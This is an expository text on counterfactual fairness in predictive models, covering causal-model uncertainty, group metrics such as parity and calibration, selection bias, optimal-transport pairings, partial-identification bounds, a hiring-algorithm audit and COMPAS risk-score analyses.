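Russell and colleagues train a predictor to be accurate while penalising it for unfairness in each model, and increase the penalty until at least 95% of people meet the condition in every model. They tried this on the Black and white students in the law school survey, using the knowledge-based model and the additive-error model. As they made ε smaller, the predictions became less accurate and moved towards the constant.

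They also used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. Both causal models contained hidden variables for juvenile and adult criminality, but one had extra arrows, such as an effect of prior offences on a commercial risk score. Even with a small δ, their classifiers were considerably more accurate than a constant prediction. Some other results used a δ of 0.5, which lets the prediction change by more than ε half of the time and is hard to describe as fair to the person concerned.

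The guarantee covers only the models on the list. If membership in group 1 really added 20 points, (X − 7.5A)/20 would raise our applicant's prediction by 0.625, five times the tolerance. In the NIPS reviews of *When Worlds Collide* (2017), one reviewer asked where the list would come from, and objected that the method needs every equation and every distribution of the hidden variables. Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data don't supply these. Another reviewer suspected that the counterfactuals would depend heavily on how the modeller described the hidden variables, and wanted to see many more than two or three models.

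### Searching for plausible graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* produces a longer list of graphs automatically. Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to examine, so the study uses an algorithm that searches for graphs that fit the data well. It runs the algorithm on many random resamples of the data and each time keeps all the graphs that imply the same independences as the best one. For each graph, it fits equations, generates counterfactual features and counts how many people's predictions change. This gives a range of counts, which researchers can narrow by ruling out some arrows beforehand.

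The researchers first simulated 1,000 people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. They trained classifiers on X₁ and X₂ but not A. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, when they changed A from 0 to 1. The switch rate is the share of negative predictions that became positive.

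| Restriction on the graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| X₁ and X₂ cannot affect A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A cannot affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A cannot affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

Every row uses the same data. Under one restriction, the classifier appears to treat more than half of the people with negative predictions unfairly, and under another it appears almost perfectly fair. Both intervals are fairly narrow, but they don't overlap, so at least one must miss the true rate. An interval is narrow when the graphs allowed by the restriction give similar rates, which can happen because the restriction excludes the correct ones.

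The study then used real data from 48,842 US census records to test classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without restrictions, the test suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers ruled out any causes of age, sex, race and native country, it indicated with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. This restriction is easy to defend for sex, since factors such as working hours do not determine a person's sex.

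The other dataset was a version of the Broward County court records, with 4,920 defendants for training and 1,230 for testing. The researchers again left race out of the classifiers' inputs, and assumed that nothing else in the records affects race, age or sex. Of the white defendants whom logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African American, with an interval from 24.5% to 29.1%. Of the African American defendants whom it predicted would reoffend, 39.1% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

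These figures are strong evidence of unfairness if race affects the recorded features in roughly the way the fitted equations describe. But the search algorithm assumes no hidden common causes and no sample selection. Court records are a selected sample because they contain only people charged with a crime. If police charge members of one group more readily, the defendants from each group will differ in ways that appear in the equations as effects of race.

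For another classifier, the interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%, so every graph gave almost exactly the same answer. But the graphs were all used with linear equations and a single U for each person in both groups. Because the interval varies only the graph, it doesn't account for the possibility that these other assumptions are wrong.

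## What group comparisons and recorded outcomes can show

A school that doesn't trust any causal model can still use just its ordinary records to compare its predictions with what later happened, or to compare the predictions for one group with those for another. Neither check can show without further assumptions that a predictor is counterfactually fair, though a group comparison can sometimes show that it isn't.

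### Recorded outcomes come from one world

At the end of the year, the school has a recorded outcome, Y, for every student it admitted. Three common measures compare the predictions with Y:

- **Accuracy** is how closely the predictions match the outcomes.
- **Calibration** within groups means that if the model gives some students a 60% chance of passing, about 60% of them pass, whichever group they belong to.
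- **Equalized odds** means that the model's error rates are the same in every group.

A perfect predictor does well on all three but can still be counterfactually unfair, as the earlier bank example showed. Y is what happened to each person as a member of their actual group, so it includes any effect the group had.

Imperfect predictors have the same problem. Suppose half of the students in each group are well prepared and half are poorly prepared. Well-prepared students score one band higher on the entrance test, and so does anyone who belongs to group 1. The chance of passing the first year depends only on the score band, and the model predicts it exactly:

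| Group | Preparation | Score band | Students | Predicted chance of passing | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Poor | Low | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 0 | Good | Middle | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| 1 | Poor | Middle | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| 1 | Good | High | 500 | 80% | 400 |

The model is calibrated in both groups, and nobody could predict better from the group and the score. Yet every student's prediction would change by 20 percentage points if their group changed.

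A counterfactually fair alternative would predict a 50% chance of passing for poorly prepared students and 70% for well-prepared students, regardless of group. It would fail the calibration check, because among students with a prediction of 50%, 40% would pass in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Choosing between the two models by calibration would therefore mean choosing the unfair one.

Y can also be a poor record of what happened. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts record only crimes that someone reports and a prosecutor pursues. If the police are biased, a defendant's race can affect whether a crime is recorded even if it doesn't affect whether the defendant commits one.

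One experiment on census data simulated a protected attribute and added errors to the recorded incomes of one group. On the faulty records, an ordinary model was right 82.8% of the time and a counterfactually fair one 77.0%. On data without the added errors, the ordinary model was right 80.3% of the time and the fair one 82.0%. A researcher who had only the faulty records would have concluded that fairness reduced accuracy.

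The problem is worse when Y is a past decision, such as whether the school made an offer. Silva points out that nobody knows which past rejections were mistakes, so a model that reproduces the old decisions may reproduce their bias.

Silva acknowledges that a school might reasonably ask whether admitting applicants helps them if the disadvantages that lowered their scores will also make them more likely to fail the course. The recorded outcome Y is still useful evidence about that risk, because the students will take the course in the actual world. Silva suggests that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for instance by making it easier to transfer to another programme.

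### What a gap between groups can refute

Demographic parity does not depend on Y and requires only that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. In the table above, the unfair model's average prediction is 50% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, so it would fail a parity check. The fair alternative's average prediction is 60% in both groups.

Parity follows from counterfactual fairness if A is ignorable. For any prediction y,

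P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1).

The first equality follows from counterfactual fairness, because if changing group leaves the distribution of each person's prediction the same, it also leaves the distribution across group 0 the same. The second follows from ignorability, which means that if the members of group 0 had been in group 1, they would have had the same distribution of predictions as the actual members of group 1. The third holds because Ŷ₁ is the actual prediction for anyone in group 1.

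If A is ignorable and the predictions differ between groups by more than chance can explain, the predictor is not counterfactually fair. The school can conclude this without knowing any equations or how a person's two scores are related. Kusner and colleagues noted in 2017 that some of their causal models imply parity and that data can falsify this implication. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves for the Berkeley case that a valid test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness if nothing confounds the relationship between sex and the other variables.

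Under that assumption, Berkeley's gap in admission rates would count against counterfactual fairness as defined in 2017, but not necessarily against a path-specific version that allows department choice to influence admission.

Equal rates don't confirm counterfactual fairness. They also occurred in the earlier example where group membership reversed everybody's test result. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a less extreme case, in which a university could satisfy parity by admitting only women who had faced few barriers. Some of the rejected women might have been admitted if they had been men, but nobody could tell from the admission rates.

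### When the people in the data are a selected sample

A gap between groups refutes counterfactual fairness only if A is ignorable among the people in the data. In the earlier example, where group 1 gains ten points but its applicants have lower background values, suppose U averages 50 in group 0 and 45 in group 1, with the same spread in both. The three formulas then give:

| Formula | Average prediction, group 0 | Average prediction, group 1 | Parity | Counterfactually fair |
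|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/20 | 2.5 | 2.75 | No | No |
| (X − 5A)/20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| (X − 10A)/20 | 2.5 | 2.25 | No | Yes |

The only fair formula in the table fails the parity check, and an unfair one passes. The gap in the last row exists because the two sets of applicants differ in U, which the fair formula measures correctly.

Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version of this for birth sex, which they treat as ignorable in the whole population. Every counterfactually fair predictor is guaranteed to satisfy parity in a selected sample only if sex is still ignorable after selection. This requires selection to meet a condition that resembles counterfactual fairness: a person's chance of being in the data, divided by the average chance for their group, would stay the same if their sex were different.

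They show that the popular census dataset of 48,842 people mentioned earlier can't meet this condition. It includes everyone in the census who worked at least some hours, earned more than $100 in the year and met a few similar criteria. They estimate that women were a little less than half as likely as men to be included. But a woman who met the criteria was certain to be included, so for the condition to hold, her chance of inclusion as a man would have to be more than twice as high, or over 200%, which is impossible.

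Such a contradiction can rule out ignorability, but finding none doesn't establish it. Fawkes and colleagues suggest asking how people entered the data. A full census or a random sample of the population would be safe, but a dataset of law school applicants is neither. For race, Fawkes and colleagues don't assume ignorability even at birth.

Fawkes and colleagues also give an example in which the usual models would be intuitively unfair. In the example, a disability halves the time a person can study. Anyone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding applicant without it. A model that assumes U has the same distribution among applicants with and without the disability would instead imply that a typical disabled applicant would have been a typical applicant without the disability.

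Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise such a person. If two applicants have the same score and only one has the disability, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without it, so a sensible fair predictor should rate that applicant at least as highly as the other. This is a good defence of the definition when the causal model is right, but it doesn't help a school that estimates the effect of the disability from its applicants. If the disability lowers scores by ten points but disabled applicants would otherwise score ten points higher than the rest, the two groups' average scores will be equal, and the school will conclude that no adjustment is necessary.

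### The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the implication runs in both directions. Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity is essentially the one above, with the assumption that background variables are independent of A. For the other direction, they show how to turn any predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one:

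1. Take a predictor that satisfies parity, and call its prediction for a person u.
2. Treat u as the person's background variable. Parity makes u independent of A, as a background variable should be in their model.
3. Define a new predictor that simply outputs u.
4. Change A. Since u is a background variable, it stays the same, and so does the prediction.

Silva argues that the proof wrongly treats u as a real background variable, and so holds it fixed when an applicant's group changes. The predictor calculates u from A and X, so if a change of group would change the applicant's score, it may also change u. Suppose u is 1 for applicants who pass the entrance test and 0 for those who fail, and equal shares of both groups pass. If changing each applicant's group would reverse their result, it would also reverse their u.

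Rosenblatt and Witter say that they chose their own causal model. They contrast their result with earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness when both the predictor and the causal model are given. Their construction therefore supports only the much weaker claim that someone can invent a model in which any given predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair. The school needs to know whether its predictor is fair in the model that describes its applicants.

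De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for classifiers in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. If a school accepts the same share of both groups, it can pair accepted applicants in one group with accepted applicants in the other, and do the same for rejected applicants. If it then declares the members of each pair to be counterfactual versions of each other, no decision appears to depend on an applicant's group. De Lara and colleagues warn that organisations could use such pairings for "fair-washing" and argue that they should have to justify their choice of pairings.

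Silva grants that strong causal assumptions can make parity sufficient in special cases. If A is ignorable, the equation X = 10A + U is true, and the school considers only formulas of the form (X − cA)/20, then parity requires c = 10, which gives the fair formula. But this result depends mostly on the equation, which assumes that each person would have the same U in either group.

Under ignorability, counterfactual fairness as originally defined implies parity, but parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness do not, in general, imply parity. The claim that counterfactual fairness and parity are equivalent still circulates, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for example, repeats it as an established result.

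Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments in which two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, fairness and speed. One measures how far each person is above or below their own group's average, then puts everyone on a common scale. Silva objects that the comparison misrepresents the existing algorithms. For instance, it replaces the 2017 method that uses only non-descendants of A with one that uses every feature except A, the approach Kusner and colleagues were arguing against.

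### Matching the metric to the source of bias

Anthis and Veitch take a more careful approach, in which the causes of bias in the data determine which group metric, if any, corresponds to counterfactual fairness. They work through three situations:

| Source of bias | Example | Corresponding metric |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether a crime is recorded, but not whether it happens | Demographic parity |
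| Selection on the outcome | Sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have the lab tests that put them in the data | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Financial records and group membership affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

The lab tests show why the metric changes. Sick people are more common in the data than in the population, and the excess may differ between rich and poor. A fair predictor of disease could then give the two groups different predictions overall. But if only disease and wealth affect who gets tested, selection doesn't distort a comparison among people who have the disease, or among people who don't. Within each set, the fair predictor's predictions should have the same distribution for rich and poor, as equalized odds requires.

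Anthis and Veitch checked the correspondence by training a counterfactually fair predictor on census data with each kind of simulated bias. They then measured the difference between the two groups on each metric, where zero means that the predictor satisfies it:

| Simulated bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
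| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the predictor nearly satisfies the corresponding metric and clearly fails the other two, so an auditor who chose the wrong metric would reject a fair predictor.

Anthis and Veitch must assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects don't cancel out exactly, to infer counterfactual fairness from the group metric. This assumption excludes the world in which group membership reverses every result but leaves the pass rates equal. Exact cancellation may be rare in nature, but a designer can produce it on purpose. If the school adjusts its predictor until the two groups' predictions match, it is trying to create the kind of balance that faithfulness rules out. The assumption is therefore easier to defend when nobody has tuned the predictor to satisfy the metric.

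They also assume that nothing else causes both A and the other variables, and that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious". Their setup excludes anything in a person's file that A affects and that is also causally connected to Y. A law school's data would violate this condition if group membership affected the quality of people's schooling and schooling affected their grades. The four-row example of calibrated predictions also violates it, which is why checking calibration there led to the wrong model.

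### Pairing people across groups

De Lara and colleagues also use pairings in place of equations. They match the people in one group to the people in the other and treat each match as a counterfactual. Many matchings are possible, so they choose one with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient ways to rearrange one distribution into another. The chosen matching minimizes the total squared difference between people's features and those of their matches.

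With a single feature, this method preserves ranks. If our group 0 applicant's score of 60 is higher than 84% of scores in group 0, the method assigns the score that is higher than 84% of scores in group 1. With several features, the matching is more complicated. Using the measurements of 260 women and 247 men, De Lara and colleagues calculated that an 80 kg, 190 cm tall man would, as a woman, weigh 59 kg and be 177 cm tall.

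The results look realistic because the method fits them to the other group's actual distribution. By contrast, when De Lara and colleagues applied a linear causal model to the law school survey, some of the hypothetical students had grade-point averages above the maximum of 4.0.

But realistic results can still be the wrong counterfactuals. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterfactuals as the true causal model if A is ignorable, each person's features and group determine their background variables exactly, and the change of group has a suitable mathematical form. For a single feature, the last condition means that the change preserves everyone's rank. The school's equation satisfies it, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change the order.

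Using ranks can't solve the selection problem, however. In the selected sample above, the average scores are 50 in group 0 and 55 in group 1. The applicant is ten points above their group's average, so the method would assign them a score of 65 in group 1 instead of the true 70. If people's ranks would change with their group, the method would be wrong even without selection.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves that, in a certain kind of causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a hidden variable V. In the paper's example, V is a student's intrinsic ability, and the features are signals such as homework and class participation.

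The test first calculates V from the student's features and group. It then compares the distributions of predictions for students who have the same V but belong to different groups. If the calculated V is correct for every student, this comparison needs only observed data.

A simulation shows why overall parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. High ability raises the main feature in one group and lowers it in the other, so a fair predictor must treat high values in one group like low values in the other. But a standard method for enforcing overall parity matched high values with high values. This removed the difference between the groups but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness.

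The equivalence depends on V being independent of A and exactly recoverable from the features and A. Neither assumption is easy to check when V is something like intrinsic ability. Using the law school survey data, the researchers estimated V in two ways and again tried the method that enforces overall parity. The method cut measured counterfactual unfairness to about 9% of the original model's when V came from a causal model like Kusner and colleagues', but made it more than sixteen times as large when V came from a neural network.

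The paper also draws new values for the other influences on a student's features, such as a distracting neighbour, in both the actual and the hypothetical group. The test therefore compares the range of predictions for students of the same ability in the two groups, not one student's actual prediction with the prediction that student would have received in the other group. The two ranges could still match if changing group raised some of those students' predictions and lowered others'.

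### An audit of four million job applications

Group comparisons can reveal important disparities without relying on a hidden variable. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the hiring algorithms of the company pymetrics, using data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

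Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest. The games contained no explicit demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

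The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. A position shows adverse impact if one group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled figures show no adverse impact.

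The results were different for individual positions. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants from the group had reported their race:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

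These percentages already include a correction for testing many positions at once. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide such differences. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the average may look fair.

The audit is strong evidence that some models recommended Black and Asian applicants at much lower rates. US guidelines treat such a disparity as a reason for scrutiny, regardless of what would have happened to a particular applicant in another group. Whether the audit also shows that the models violate counterfactual fairness depends on ignorability, which is doubtful here because people chose which jobs to apply for and about 60% of applicants have no recorded race.

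The absence of adverse impact also doesn't show that a model treated each applicant fairly. Effects can cancel within a position, as they did across positions, and the four-fifths rule allows sizeable gaps. The figure of 11,513 extra recommendations for Black applicants is a total, so it doesn't identify which rejected applicants would have been recommended if they had been white.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated one kind of counterfactual for individuals. They took a random sample of 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run its models for other jobs on the same game results. The resulting data covered 939 applicants and 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. They could do this because an applicant's game results don't depend on the job. To do the same for race, the researchers would need to know how each applicant would have played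 the games if they had grown up in another racial group.

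## Bounds on counterfactual unfairness

Data can set limits on how many people's decisions depend on their group, even when the data can't show the exact number. Statisticians call these limits bounds and the search for them partial identification. The simplest bounds need only the acceptance rate in each group.

Suppose A is ignorable, and the law school accepts 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, using a rule with no random element. Write these rates as p₀ and p₁. Because A is ignorable, p₀ is also the share of all applicants whom the school would accept if everybody belonged to group 0, and p₁ is the share if everybody belonged to group 1. Let c be the share whom it would accept whatever their group. Then p₀ − c would get in only as members of group 0, and p₁ − c only as members of group 1. The share whose decision would change with their group is therefore

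(p₀ − c) + (p₁ − c) = p₀ + p₁ − 2c.

Nobody can observe c, but it can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be below zero, or below p₀ + p₁ − 1, because two sets that together make up more than 100% of the applicants must overlap. Putting these extremes into the formula gives

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ share whose decision would change ≤ the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁.

The table shows the extremes for this school and for a more selective one that accepts 5% of group 0 and 10% of group 1.

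| Rates in groups 0 and 1 | Case | Accepted whatever their group | Only in group 0 | Only in group 1 | Never accepted | Decision would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | Fewest changes | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 40% and 60% | Most changes | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% and 10% | Fewest changes | 5% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 5% and 10% | Most changes | 0% | 5% | 10% | 85% | 15% |

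The selective school's range is much narrower because it would reject most people in either group. But 15% of all applicants can include everyone it accepted. Of the people it accepted from group 1, between half and all would have been rejected as members of group 0. Of those it accepted from group 0, anywhere from none to all would have been rejected as members of group 1.

Whenever the two rates differ, the lower bound is above zero and the rule is not counterfactually fair, as a parity check would also show. The upper bound is zero only if the school accepts everybody or nobody, so acceptance rates can't show that any other rule is fair. Without ignorability, the school knows each applicant's decision only in their actual group, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

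### Narrowing the range

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic to bound the share of patients a treatment harms. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the basic bound to Gadbury and colleagues in 2004 and describes how characteristics recorded before treatment can tighten it.

Suppose the protected attribute is sex, and half of the school's applicants were born in the north and half in the south. Of those born in the north, the school accepts 70% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. Of those born in the south, it accepts 10% and 30%. The overall rates are still 40% and 60%, but the formula now gives a range of 20% to 40% in each region and therefore for all applicants, down from 20% to 100%.

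This works only if group membership, A, is ignorable within each region of birth and doesn't affect where people are born. The test score can't be used this way, because group membership may affect it. The range shrinks to a single number only if the recorded characteristics perfectly predict the decision in at least one of the two groups, which is rare.

Combining bounds carelessly can also make a range too wide. In the original example, between 20% and 60% of applicants would get in only as members of group 1, and between 0% and 40% only as members of group 0. The difference between these shares is exactly 20 percentage points, the same as the difference between the acceptance rates, because both shares depend on the same c. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this dependence and gives a range of −20 to 60 percentage points. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of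 benefit* (2023) finds an error of this kind in published bounds for medical trials.

### Assuming that nobody is worse off in group 1

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that moving from group 0 to group 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the range shrinks to a single value. Everyone who would get in as a member of group 0 would also get in as a member of group 1, so c equals p₀ and the share whose decision would change is p₁ − p₀. This share is 20% for the first school and 5% for the selective one, which is the lower end of each range.

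The assumption gives the smallest amount of unfairness that fits the data, so a school that wants to look fair has a reason to make it, even though it may sound like an admission that group 1 has an advantage.

Like the earlier pass rates, the acceptance rates can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. Monotonicity holds in the "fewest changes" rows of the table and fails in the "most changes" rows, although the rates are the same.

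A school that finds the assumption too strong can weaken it by limiting h, the share of applicants who would get in only as members of group 0. The share whose decision would change is (p₁ − p₀) + 2h. Each percentage point of h adds two points to this share, because another point of applicants must get in only as members of group 1 to keep the admission rates the same. If the first school could defend a limit of 3% on h, its range would be 20% to 26%. The school would have to base that limit on knowledge of how group membership affects people's scores.

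### Bounds for people with the same profile

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, bound a quantity closer to the 2017 definition. They consider people in the disadvantaged group who share the same values of certain recorded features, and ask how much their chance of a favourable decision would change if they had belonged to the other group. They assume the causal graph is correct and contains no hidden common causes.

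Under these assumptions, they prove that the data determine the answer unless the profile includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction. The school's test result is such a feature. Suppose the school uses a model that admits applicants with these probabilities:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 70% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 80% |

An applicant from group 0 who failed had a 20% chance of admission. In group 1, their chance would have been 30% if they had still failed and 80% if they had passed. We don't know whether they would have passed, so Wu and colleagues use both extremes and conclude that changing group would raise the chance by 10 to 60 percentage points.

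This bound is valid but can be wider than necessary, because it ignores the pass rates. Suppose 50% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 pass. Then at most 10% of all applicants would fail in both groups, which is a fifth of those who would fail in group 0. At least four-fifths of the applicants who failed in group 0 would therefore have passed in group 1. Their average chance of admission in group 1 would be at least 70%, so the increase is between 50 and 60 points.

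Wu and colleagues use the bounds to judge whether a model is fair, allowing a small amount of unfairness (five percentage points in their experiments). A model passes if both bounds are within five points of zero. It fails if both are more than five points above zero or both are more than five points below it. Otherwise, the data aren't enough to determine whether the model passes or fails.

The same bounds can help build a fairer classifier. The method works on any trained classifier, without retraining it, by changing some of its decisions at random. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints, determines how often to change each kind of decision. It minimizes the number of final decisions that disagree with the recorded outcomes while keeping the bounds within five points of zero for every profile.

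Wu and colleagues first tried this on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they could calculate the true effects. Before any correction, they compared their bounds with the truth for the four possible profiles:

| Profile | Lower bound | True change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.5 points | +32.8 points | +39.9 points |
| 2 | +17.7 points | +46.7 points | +47.1 points |
| 3 | −8.2 points | −3.8 points | +14.7 points |
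| 4 | +14.5 points | +14.5 points | +37.4 points |

All four ranges contain the true value. For profile 3, the true change is within the five-point tolerance, but the bounds are too wide to show it.

They then compared four ways of building a classifier, including two of the methods that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. These are the results for logistic regression on the simulated data and on 65,123 census records, where the protected attribute was sex:

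| Method | Accuracy, simulated data | Accuracy, census data | Within five points for every profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 60.4% | 77.2% | No |
| Only non-descendants of the attribute | 56.6% | 66.9% | Yes |
| Additive-error model | 59.7% | 73.9% | No |
| Correction using bounds | 62.5% | 69.5% | Yes |

Using bounds reduced accuracy less than discarding every descendant of the protected attribute did. The additive-error model failed on the simulated data because the equations that generated it weren't additive. For people with one profile, changing their group would have changed the decision from certain rejection to certain acceptance.

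The census result is less certain because an algorithm chose the causal graph after the researchers specified a rough time order for the variables, and a hidden common cause could invalidate the bounds. The profiles can also hide differences between people. In the simulation, each profile included only two of the three features, so opposite effects on people who differed in the third could cancel out.

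### Sampling models that fit the data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allow for hidden common causes and don't assume a particular form for the equations. Their method has five steps:

1. **Learn candidate graphs.** A search algorithm called Fast Causal Inference looks for causal graphs that fit the independences in the data, including graphs with hidden common causes.
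2. **Remove implausible graphs.** The researchers use background knowledge, such as the fact that a criminal charge can't change a defendant's age.
3. **Give each hidden cause a finite number of states.** These replace background variables that could in reality take infinitely many values.
4. **Sample models.** A computer repeatedly draws probabilities for the hidden states, and rules for how people in each state respond, that could have produced the records. It calculates the counterfactual quantity in each sampled model.
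5. **Report an interval.** The computer sorts the results and gives the range that contains the middle 95%.

The simplification in the third step loses nothing that matters here. However complicated people's backgrounds are, four states are enough for two groups and a pass-or-fail test, one for each combination of a person's two results. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) prove a general version for any causal graph whose recorded variables have finitely many values. If hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, 17 states for each hidden cause are enough for the quantities that Rho and colleagues study.

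They tested the method on 50,000 simulated records, and its intervals contained the true values of all three effects they measured. They then applied it to COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the Florida court records discussed earlier. The score runs from 1 to 10, and they counted anything above 5 as high. They also reduced each of the other variables to two values. Age, for example, became under or over 30, and prior offences became at most two or more than two. For each protected attribute, they used a single graph and kept 4,000 sampled models after discarding the first 2,000.

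### What the COMPAS intervals show

For race, the counterfactual effect was exactly zero, so the score met the 2017 definition. This result comes entirely from the graph, which has no path of arrows from race to the score.

African-American defendants were nevertheless about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to confounding, meaning hidden causes related to both race and the score, such as a person's neighbourhood. Their 95% interval for this "spurious effect" runs from 23.5 to 27.7 points. Their formula compares different people, so it is misleading to describe the effect, as they do, as the amount by which a non-African-American person's chance of a high score would rise if that person had been African-American. When race has no effect on the score, the formula reduces to the ordinary gap between the groups, which was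 25.4 points in the data.

The finding of zero therefore depends on the graph being right about which arrows are missing. Rho and colleagues open with an example in which racial bias affects a defendant's prior record, which then affects the score. A graph with those two arrows would not guarantee a zero effect. They acknowledge that another search algorithm could produce a different graph. They also argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, since an algorithm may use or infer information such as a person's postcode and so disadvantage African-American defendants.

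For age and sex, the graphs do allow an effect. The table gives the 95% intervals for the change in the probability of a high score, using the 2017 definition:

| Change | Prior offences | Charge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | +2.9 to +36.7 points |
| Under 30 to over 30 | More than two | Felony | +1.2 to +25.4 points |
| Female to male | At most two | Misdemeanour | +7.9 to +47.4 points |
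| Female to male | At most two | Felony | −6.3 to +31.0 points |
| Female to male | More than two | Misdemeanour | −35.6 to +6.6 points |
| Female to male | More than two | Felony | −40.8 to −2.0 points |

For age, the sampling did not converge for people with at most two prior offences, so the study gives no result for them. For sex, the intervals suggest that being male would raise some women's scores and lower others'. An average over all women could hide this difference.

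Both intervals for age in the table suggest that being older would raise the chance of a high score. But when Rho and colleagues separated the direct effect of becoming older from its effect through criminal records, the interval for the direct effect was −23.5 to +0.1 points, which leans toward a decrease. They note that these results don't necessarily contradict each other, since they concern different quantities and different sets of people. Still, the intervals are wide and lean in opposite directions, so they give little basis for saying how age affects the score.

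### Why more data can't remove the influence of the prior

Rho and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, so their 95% intervals for age and sex also depend on their choice of prior, a probability distribution over the possible models before seeing the data. This choice isn't in the court records. Updating the prior with the records produces the posterior, which gives more weight to models that predict the records well.

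With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering, but it still matters for the association between a person's two potential outcomes, because the data contain no information about that association. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022) explain in *Bayesian Causal Inference* that the posterior for the association is the same as its prior, unless the separate distributions of the outcomes restrict it.

Suppose three analysts study the first school, with so much data that they know the acceptance rates are exactly 40% and 60%. Each still needs a prior for h, the share of applicants who would get in only as members of group 0, which could be anything from 0% to 40%. Every value of h in that range makes the records equally likely, so the data don't change the analysts' priors.

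| Prior belief about h | 95% interval for the share whose decision would change |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 40% | 22% to 98% |
| 98% of it between 0% and 10% | 20.5% to 39.9% |
| 98% of it between 30% and 40% | 80.1% to 99.5% |

In the last two rows, the analysts spread the 98% evenly over the stated range and the remaining 2% evenly over the other possible values. Their intervals don't overlap, and data from another million applicants wouldn't bring them closer. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data narrow the possible values to a region, and the prior determines what we believe within it.

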